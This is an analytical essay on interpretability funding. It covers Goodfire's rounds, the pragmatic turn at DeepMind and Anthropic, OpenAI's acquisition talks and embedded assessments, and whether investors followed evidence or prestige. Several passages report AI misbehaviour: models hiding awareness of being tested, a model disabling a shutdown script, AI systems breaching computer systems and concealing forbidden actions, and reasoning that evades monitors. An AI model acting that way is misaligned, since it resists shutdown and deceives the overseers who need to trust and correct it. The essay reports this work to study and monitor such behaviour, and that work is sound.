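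| CTGT | February 2025 | $7.2 million | Gradient | Finding and adjusting the activations behind unwanted behaviour | No |

Guide Labs differs most from Goodfire. It builds concepts into a model from the start rather than searching for them in a finished one. This avoids the problem that two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features, but it requires customers to adopt a new model, which has to compete with models from much richer companies. Martian needs less understanding of any one model, because it can save customers money by predicting which model will answer a question well enough at the lowest price.

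Goodfire's Series B was about six times as large as the three venture rounds in the table combined. Investors had backed several approaches to understanding models, but had put most of their money into Goodfire, which was still changing its methods.

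## December 2025 to December 2026: laboratories change course and become customers

While investors were paying more for Goodfire, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were turning away from the goal of explaining whole networks. DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 and Anthropic's on 3 December 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, then brought in the company's researchers to study OpenAI's models. The laboratories had grown doubtful about complete explanations, but they still had a use for interpretability because they had a growing number of misbehaving models to investigate.

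### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

DeepMind had deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, after its disappointing tests. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had also stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Researchers could also now study real examples of worrying behaviour, because some models cheated on tasks or behaved differently when they recognised a test.

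Under the new approach, a project starts with a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose standard tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from zero to about 8 per cent.

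SAEs did no better than this simple direction, although in 2024 they had steered Claude 3 Sonnet in cases where such directions mostly failed. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it is hard to know whether steering has removed a model's awareness of the test or changed its behaviour through some side effect.

In a second example, DeepMind's researchers did not need access to the model's internals to explain its behaviour. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

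Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They said they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. In their view, dictionary learning had made "limited progress" towards reverse-engineering at best, and its reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away.

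The team still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. They remained excited about using SAEs to find evidence that a model was secretly working against its developers, though they noted that many others were already doing this. For concepts researchers could name in advance, they recommended collecting labelled examples instead. Open Philanthropy had given applicants similar guidance ten months earlier, when it asked for comparisons with strong alternatives. The team credited Chris Potts, Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt and others with making similar arguments first.

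One commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team's members agreed that some of the field should do research driven purely by curiosity, though they disagreed about how much priority to give it. But they thought researchers already favoured such work because they enjoyed it. They could not rule out that a full explanation of networks would become possible with more time and investment. Neel Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, and called the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

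Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic, blamed the field's "genius worship culture" and named Chris Olah. He gave no evidence that researchers had followed Olah rather than results, and Olah's early work had included results that others could reproduce. DeepMind's own account suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the team chose a measure it could steadily improve and took too long to ask what the improvement was for.

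### Anthropic moves towards monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributed the change partly to the difficulty of fully explaining a model's mechanisms, but more to new demands for the team's help.

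Demand for interpretability came partly from the growing difficulty of monitoring models by reading what they write. Developers often look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, developers will increasingly have to inspect models' internal activations.

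The other demand was for investigations of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and the model's written explanation may be incomplete or false.

Anthropic's newer tools translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. They train the first, AV, to describe an activation x in words, and the second, AR, to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

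t = AV(x)

x' = AR(t)

Training rewards the pair for making x' close to x. The setup resembles an SAE, but the middle step is text instead of a list of numbered features, so researchers can read it without first labelling millions of features. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could converge on wording that helps with the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with the alternative tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is better evidence than Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective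 experiment, in which every successful team could search the training data as well as the model.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the 2025 study in which SAEs failed to improve on ordinary probes, went on to help decide what the laboratories would do instead. By 2026 Kantamneni was a lead author of Anthropic's text-based method, and Engels had helped write DeepMind's pragmatic programme.

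Anthropic continued to use dictionary learning. Its plain-language account of the new method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), says the company has learned "a great deal" from tools such as SAEs, but adds that researchers still have to interpret their complicated outputs. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a study of how to use features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. The June *Circuits Updates* called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new version of them. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like remarks at a lab meeting, so they show continued use but provide little evidence of its priorities.

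By October, Anthropic's researchers were also improving the Jacobian lens, a simpler way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many tokens, but some tokens give very noisy results. The version in the October *Circuits Updates* sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

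According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Dario Amodei had wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and four weeks before that year began, the team was still some way from his goal.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

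OpenAI also needed investigators. On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. It also reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the same period about both a partnership and an acquisition.

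The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire's leaders turned OpenAI down because they thought they could be more valuable in some other way. They may have expected a higher price later or thought an independent company would do more good. Independence also had commercial value, since an OpenAI subsidiary would have struggled to sell its services to Anthropic or Google.

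The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. If the Series B investors bought 12 per cent of the company for their $150 million, their stake would have been worth about $600 million at a price of $5 billion, ignoring any special terms in their contracts. That would have been a paper gain of about $450 million within nine months. OpenAI explored a purchase but did not complete one, so nobody has yet received that money.

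### How far an offer is evidence for the methods

OpenAI was in some ways better placed than a venture capital firm to judge Goodfire. It had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and knew how much they left out. It also had unreleased models to try Goodfire's tools on, and breaches to explain. If its researchers tried the tools on those breaches and then recommended paying $5 billion, that would be strong evidence that the tools are useful. Neither company has published such a test, so outsiders can't tell whether one took place.

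OpenAI also had reasons to buy Goodfire that did not depend on its tools. Few people have experience in this research, and buying a company is a quick way to hire a whole team. Anthropic was one of Goodfire's investors, so a purchase would have taken a supplier of expertise away from a rival. If OpenAI valued the staff at $4 billion and keeping them from competitors at $1 billion (both figures are invented), it would have paid $5 billion even if it expected to discard the software. Without OpenAI's real figures, it is impossible to tell from the price how much it thought the methods were worth.

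Urgency may also make it reasonable for a company that has just suffered several breaches to pay for a method with a modest chance of explaining them. Its willingness to pay would show how costly the breaches were, and the method might still fail most of the time.

Even if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the purchase would have been weak support for dictionary learning. Goodfire began with that method but had moved on from it by the time of the talks. It was using probes for monitoring and had retired its SAE demonstration, and Nick Cammarata, whose work had particularly interested Altman, thought SAEs were largely unnecessary.

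Repeated use of a tool would be more informative than an offer to buy the company. If OpenAI's engineers tried Goodfire's software alongside their own probes and kept choosing it, that would show it helped them. The tool could still help without explaining the model correctly. An engineer might follow a misleading label to a bad batch of training data, remove the data and fix the problem, but a safety assessor could not rely on the same label to declare a model trustworthy.

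### Goodfire and Transluce inside OpenAI

On the day The Information published its report, OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside the company to study its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they could use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

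Altman had promised more than this in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Later that month, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including that they give the company time to fix problems before publishing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

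Goodfire and Transluce accepted very different jobs. The table compares OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz quotes, with the terms that Transluce published.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Main method | Analysing models' internals on Goodfire's platform | Reviewing tests, transcripts and chains of thought |
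| Main audience | OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Length | Not in OpenAI's description | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | Not in OpenAI's description | None, though OpenAI covers computing |
| Publication | Findings as the work progresses | A report, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part "seems a lot like" contract work. The description supports him, because OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve its models, as they would use any technical supplier's. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent oversight, since OpenAI is both the subject of the study and its main reader. Goodfire intends to publish some of what it learns.

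Goodfire's work inside OpenAI is awkward because Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, owns part of Goodfire. This would be a serious conflict of interest if Goodfire were publicly judging OpenAI's safety. It matters less for debugging, where OpenAI's engineers can check whether a suggested repair works.

Transluce's task is closer to an audit. Its staff will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect the behaviour they are meant to detect, using several models and many records from earlier training and testing. Transluce may ask for more access, and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI must approve the staff and may screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks.

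Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it cannot publish results about such models, even if it finds that OpenAI's tests missed deception. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company. Transluce may say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

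Apollo Research negotiated a longer stay at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed.

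In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, but praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced the company to admit them. Anthropic was still at the planning stage. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

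Of the four assessments at OpenAI, only Goodfire's centres on interpretability. Transluce's early work described neurons, but the published terms of its assessment list access to outputs, written reasoning and documents, and do not mention activations. Transluce may bring some of its own tools. Its pilot should finish in mid-January 2027, and it expects to return later that winter or in the spring for a broader assessment. Goodfire and METR will both look for problems in OpenAI's training. If they examine the same run, OpenAI could compare what Goodfire finds in the activations with what METR finds in the records of the model's behaviour.

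## Did the money follow the evidence or the laboratory's name?

Funders may have backed interpretability because of the experiments, because of the reputation of Anthropic and its researchers, or because even a small chance of success would be worth a great deal. Outsiders can't observe these reasons directly, but each would lead funders to act differently.

| | Evidence | Prestige | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
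| Timing | Money follows strong results | Money follows the involvement of a famous person or laboratory | Money comes whenever the price is low enough |
| After bad results | Funders give less, or pay for different work | Little changes while the famous backer stays | Little changes unless success becomes too unlikely for the price |
| Stated reasons | Experiments, including comparisons with other methods | Careers, backers and endorsements | The size of the market or the importance of the problem |
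| Groups without funding | Those with weak results | Those without connections, however good their results | Those whose success would be worth little |

### When the money came

Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were already making interpretability grants before Anthropic published its dictionary-learning results in October 2023, so those results can't explain the earlier grants. The funders were more likely taking a chance on a long shot or backing particular researchers they trusted.

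Goodfire's seed round is harder to classify. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that deals took an average of 83 days to close, with firms that invest in young companies closing faster. Goodfire announced its seed round 86 days after Anthropic published the Sonnet paper, so an investor who first took an interest the week the paper came out would have had enough time to close the deal.

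However, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude in the same week, so the timing fits both an investor who studied the experiments and one who had only heard about Golden Gate Claude. Menlo and Anthropic also launched their Anthology Fund that July, which gave Menlo a new reason to look for companies close to Anthropic's interests just as Goodfire was raising money.

Counting back 83 days, the average length of a deal, from the Series A announcement gives 24 January 2025. On that timeline, investors would have been making their checks while the unfavourable tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were coming out, which makes the Series A a better test of whether bad results mattered.

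### How funders reacted to bad results

Philanthropic funders' decisions were largely consistent with following the evidence. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences kept funding interpretability but demanded comparisons with simpler methods.

Venture investors, by contrast, put seven times as much into Goodfire as they had in its seed round. On the day of the announcement, *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire* (Chesley, 2025), written for the investor Work-Bench, still praised the team for pioneering SAEs "for feature discovery". This was defensible because discovery was the use of SAEs that had performed best in tests.

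A grant to train SAEs loses its purpose if SAEs fail, but these investors were buying shares in a company that could change its methods. The higher valuation is therefore not evidence of whether they had read the unfavourable papers.

### What investors look for

Research on other startups suggests that the team usually matters a great deal. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47 per cent of firms ranked the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, while 37 per cent ranked a business factor, such as the product or the market, first. Investors in young companies and in information technology were especially likely to put the team first. The published version (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) more cautiously calls the team "somewhat more important" than the business.

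Many of these decisions were also informal. Almost half of the investors said they often relied on gut feeling, and 17 per cent of those who specialised in young companies used no financial metrics. Personal connections helped determine which companies they considered. According to Gornall's (2019) summary of the survey, the average firm screened 200 companies a year and invested in four. Only about 10 per cent of deals began with an approach from the company's own management.

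Work-Bench had known Eric Ho for a long time and later recalled sketching ideas with him on a whiteboard in Goodfire's earliest days. That relationship had little to do with Anthropic's experiments or prestige.

A survey records only what investors believe about their own decisions. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, tested how investors behaved on AngelList, a website that introduces startups to investors. AngelList regularly emailed investors about promising companies, and these emails could describe the founders' backgrounds, the company's traction (such as revenue or user growth) and its existing investors. The researchers randomly left out some of this information. In the summer of 2013, they sent about 17,000 emails about 21 real startups to nearly 4,500 investors and recorded who clicked to learn more.

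| Information in the email | Effect on the share of readers who clicked |
|---|---|
| Founding team | +2.2 percentage points |
| Traction | +1.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Existing investors | +1.0 point, not statistically significant |

Information about the team raised interest by roughly 13 per cent, relative to a click rate of about 16.5 per cent among investors who opened an email. Only the least experienced investors responded to the names of existing backers, a weaker effect than would be expected if investors simply followed one another.

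This is good evidence against the simplest version of the prestige explanation, but clicking is much less of a commitment than investing. The startups typically sought about $1.3 million from individuals, and investors may behave differently in a $50 million round.

The experiment also can't separate a team's ability from its prestige. AngelList treated a team as worth mentioning if, for example, its founders had attended Stanford, Harvard or MIT, or had worked at Google or PayPal. Tom McGrath's years at DeepMind are a similar credential.

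Bernstein and colleagues examined one reason why investors might care about a team. Good founders have other options, so their decision to join a startup may show that its idea is good. If that were the only reason, investors who know the industry should pay less attention to the founders, because they can judge the idea themselves. But these investors responded to the team as strongly as others did, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This suggests that investors also cared about who would carry out the idea. In the published version, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) call investing based on the team a rational strategy.

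Goodfire's investors gave similar reasons. Menlo Ventures noted that Ho had built his last company to more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue, which is evidence that he could sell a product. It also praised Lee Sharkey for having "pioneered the use of sparse autoencoders in language models", which would not have been a reason to invest if the method had found nothing.

The dictionary-learning results therefore probably influenced investors partly by building researchers' reputations, including those of researchers who had never worked at Anthropic. Funding that came through these reputations is not prestige-based in the sense used here, because it would not have come without the results.

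### What a well-known partner adds

The prestige explanation has more support from biotechnology, where investors also have to judge young companies with unproven science. *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) examines a large sample of venture-backed biotechnology companies. Those with prominent shareholders or business partners went public sooner, and at higher valuations, than otherwise comparable companies.

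The benefit depended heavily on how much investors already knew. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, a summary of the research, compares two of the 301 companies in the sample. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the large chemical company Monsanto owned some of its shares. The researchers' model predicted that this connection would raise Invitron's market value by 91 per cent. Cytogen had a similar connection with American Cyanamid, but it was six years old, so investors could judge it on its own record, and its predicted gain was less than 1 per cent.

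Anthropic invested in Goodfire when the company was about ten months old, which is when the association would probably have mattered most. By the Series B, Goodfire had its own results, and its announcements no longer mentioned Anthropic. This fits the biotechnology study, although the announcements may have left Anthropic out simply because it had not invested again.

The weakness of the biotechnology study is that companies like Monsanto choose their partners carefully, so those partners may already have been better companies in ways the researchers could not measure. Stuart later helped design a cleaner test, using scientists instead of companies.

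*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied life scientists who became Howard Hughes investigators, a prestigious American appointment. It paired articles they had published before the appointment one-to-one with articles by winners of early-career prizes. The articles in each pair came from the same journal and year and had been cited about equally often until then. The appointment could not improve an article already in print, so any gap in later citations would show the effect of the author's new status.

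Across 3,636 pairs, the effect was small. It was largest for articles published in the year before the appointment, which received 24 extra citations over ten years, while the average comparison article had 68. Articles published at least three years before the appointment showed no sign of a benefit.

The researchers also tried a rougher comparison, matching scientists by their records but not by the quality of their articles. In this comparison, the winners' articles received about 12 per cent more citations. That gap shrank by more than a third when both articles had to come from the same journal. Measuring quality poorly can therefore make the effect of prestige look larger than it is, and the biotechnology estimates may be too high for this reason.

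Prestige mattered more for scientific articles whose quality was hard to judge, such as those on new topics or in less prominent journals. Interpretability was a new subject in 2024, and outsiders could not fully check Anthropic's results, so the company's name probably counted for more than it would have in an older field. Investors do have more reason to be careful than scientists, who lose no money when they cite the wrong paper.

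Investors may also learn to pay less for famous names. *Conveying Quality and Value in Emerging Industries* (Higgins, Stephan and Thursby, 2008) compared biotechnology companies that went public in two periods. A connection with a Nobel laureate added about $30 million to a company's value between 1989 and 1992, other things being equal, but had no statistically significant effect between 1996 and 2000. Higgins and colleagues suggest that investors had learned better ways to judge these companies. Only seven companies in the later group had a laureate, though, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

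A famous investor can also make a company better. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* reports another experiment on AngelList, in which Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues told randomly chosen job seekers when a startup had a top-tier investor. Those job seekers showed significantly more interest in the startup than job seekers who weren't told, especially if it was at an early stage. If Anthropic's investment helped Goodfire hire good researchers, an investor who paid more because of Anthropic's involvement was paying partly for a real advantage.

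### How much a demonstration should change a funder's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an investor might respond to Golden Gate Claude. Suppose that the investor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that SAEs will prove useful for controlling models. The investor also thinks that such a striking demonstration had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if SAEs are useful, and a 50 per cent chance if they aren't. The second figure is high because researchers can make a chatbot obsessed with a bridge without having a tool that anyone would buy. The new estimate is:

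P(useful | demonstration) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31

The demonstration raises the chance that SAEs work from 20 to about 31 per cent, so the investor should still expect them to fail. If a useless method had only a 5 per cent chance of producing such a demonstration, the estimate would rise to 82 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends less on how impressive the demonstration looks than on how hard it would have been to produce with a useless method.

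Bad results lower the estimate in the same way. Suppose SAE steering then loses to prompting in a careful test, a result that had a 40 per cent chance of happening if SAEs are useful and an 80 per cent chance if they aren't. The estimate falls from 31 to about 18 per cent, slightly below where it began.

### Why an investor may expect failure and still pay

The price of the shares determines how confident an investor needs to be. A second example is the $1.25 billion valuation that Goodfire announced for its Series B. Suppose that the company will be worth either $20 billion or nothing in six years, and that the investor requires an average return of 30 per cent a year. This is close to the 31 per cent that venture capitalists reported requiring in the survey by Gompers and colleagues.

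Value needed on average after six years = $1.25 billion × 1.3⁶ ≈ $6.0 billion

Chance of success needed = 6.0 / 20 ≈ 30 per cent

An investor who put the chance of success at 35 per cent would therefore buy the shares while expecting to lose everything about two times in three.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. It ignores dilution, the reduction in an investor's share of a company when the company sells new shares to others. If dilution reduced the stake by 40 per cent, the investor would need a 50 per cent chance of success. Some venture capitalists may also quote the return they want if a company succeeds, but accept a lower average across successes and failures. If they accepted an average of 10 per cent a year, they would need only about an 11 per cent chance of success.

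The Series A was much cheaper. At its reported valuation of $200 million, and with the original assumptions, investors needed a chance of success of just under 5 per cent. Suppose also that a useful SAE method would have a one-in-four chance of producing a $20 billion company. The 31 per cent estimate after Golden Gate Claude then gives an 8 per cent chance of success, which is enough. The 18 per cent estimate after the bad test gives 4.6 per cent, which is very slightly too low, so evidence can determine whether a long-shot investment is worth making.

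At the Series B price, even 8 per cent would have been far too low. With these numbers, investors would have needed better reasons than Anthropic's original demonstration, such as Goodfire's newer results, confidence that the team would find other methods, or hope that the company would be worth far more than $20 billion.

Paying a high price also doesn't prove that an investor thinks a company is worth it. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 91 per cent of venture capitalists thought companies valued at more than $1 billion were overvalued, and those who had invested in such companies were just as likely to think so.

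### Goodfire and the wider AI boom

Goodfire raised its money during a boom in AI investment. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, counted more than $100 billion of venture investment in AI companies in 2024, over 80 per cent more than in 2023. Investors also funded laboratories that had not yet produced any results. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion three weeks after Goodfire announced its seed round. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before releasing a product.

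Investors in those companies were paying for the founders and the size of the opportunity. Goodfire's three rounds total $207 million, about a tenth of what Thinking Machines Lab raised in a single round. In that market, a team with experience at DeepMind and OpenAI might well have raised a large sum without Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers.

The boom doesn't explain why Goodfire raised so much more than other companies working on similar problems. Goodfire had no such lead at the seed stage. Martian, Guide Labs and CTGT each raised between $7 million and $9 million without relying on dictionary learning, so Goodfire's choice of method doesn't seem to have brought it extra money at first. It pulled ahead later, after it had hired more well-known researchers, gained Anthropic as a shareholder and published its own work. These changes happened too close together to separate their effects.

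The best evidence that prestige attracted the money would be a group with equally good results and no famous connections that failed to raise any. Such groups are hard to find because they have no funding round to announce. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, the usual databases of startup investments include only completed deals, so researchers can't see which companies investors rejected.

McGrath's experience is the closest available comparison. In May 2024, donors gave him less than half of the $10,000 he wanted for a study of SAEs, and three months later his company raised $7 million. His reputation had hardly changed in that time, and new work from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the scientific case for SAEs only somewhat stronger. The larger differences were that he now had experienced co-founders and was offering investors a possible profit. The comparison is imperfect because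 venture firms have far more money than individual donors, and the main donor had deliberately limited his contribution. Still, it suggests that neither new evidence nor McGrath's reputation was the main reason he raised so much more.

### When trusting a laboratory is sound

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum is a clear example of reasoning from reputation. Its author, Strad, a recent graduate working in technology, argues that Goodfire's $50 million round and its backing from companies such as Anthropic make it "clear that many see something special in the startup". Strad then cites the careers of Goodfire's staff and Dario Amodei's endorsement, and calls SAEs a breakthrough without mentioning the tests in which simpler methods had beaten them. Strad was not writing as an investor, so the post is little evidence of how Menlo or Lightspeed made their decisions.

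It is reasonable for funders to give weight to Anthropic's opinion. Few people can judge a sparse autoencoder, and Anthropic backed its opinion with money, a stronger commitment than a favourable quotation. A funder with only a few days to decide might learn more from Anthropic's judgement than from trying to read the technical papers.

Trusting a laboratory's name works best when the laboratory knows something the funder doesn't. If Anthropic had tested Goodfire's tools privately and invested because they worked, its investment would have been new evidence that should have made other investors more confident. If Anthropic invested because its own published experiments had made it optimistic about interpretability, investors who had already considered those experiments would have learned much less from its decision. Amodei's public statement was about the field as a whole and gave the second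 kind of reason.

Counting the same evidence twice can change a decision. In the earlier illustration, the demonstration raised the investor's estimate from 20 to 31 per cent. Suppose the investor then treats Anthropic's decision to invest as a second, equally strong piece of evidence. The estimate rises to 45 per cent, and treating Menlo's decision as a third piece raises it to 59 per cent. If both firms were relying on the original demonstration, the investor has learned nothing new from their decisions but now thinks success is more likely than failure.

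Goodfire's backers were not all independent of one another, since Menlo and Anthropic ran the Anthology Fund together. Backers clustered in biotechnology too, where Chicago Booth reports that companies with well-known shareholders were more likely to attract prominent business partners and prestigious investment banks. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, other investors had referred about a fifth of the deals. A long list of respected backers may therefore reflect only a few separate judgements.

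Some of Goodfire's investors had information of their own. For example, Work-Bench knew Ho, and Yan-David Erlich had experience selling tools to AI teams. Their decisions deserved some separate weight as evidence about the founders and the market, but neither kind of knowledge could show that steering with features worked better than prompting. On that question, an investor in April 2025 could have learned more from AxBench, which was free to read, than from seeing that another respected investor had bought shares.
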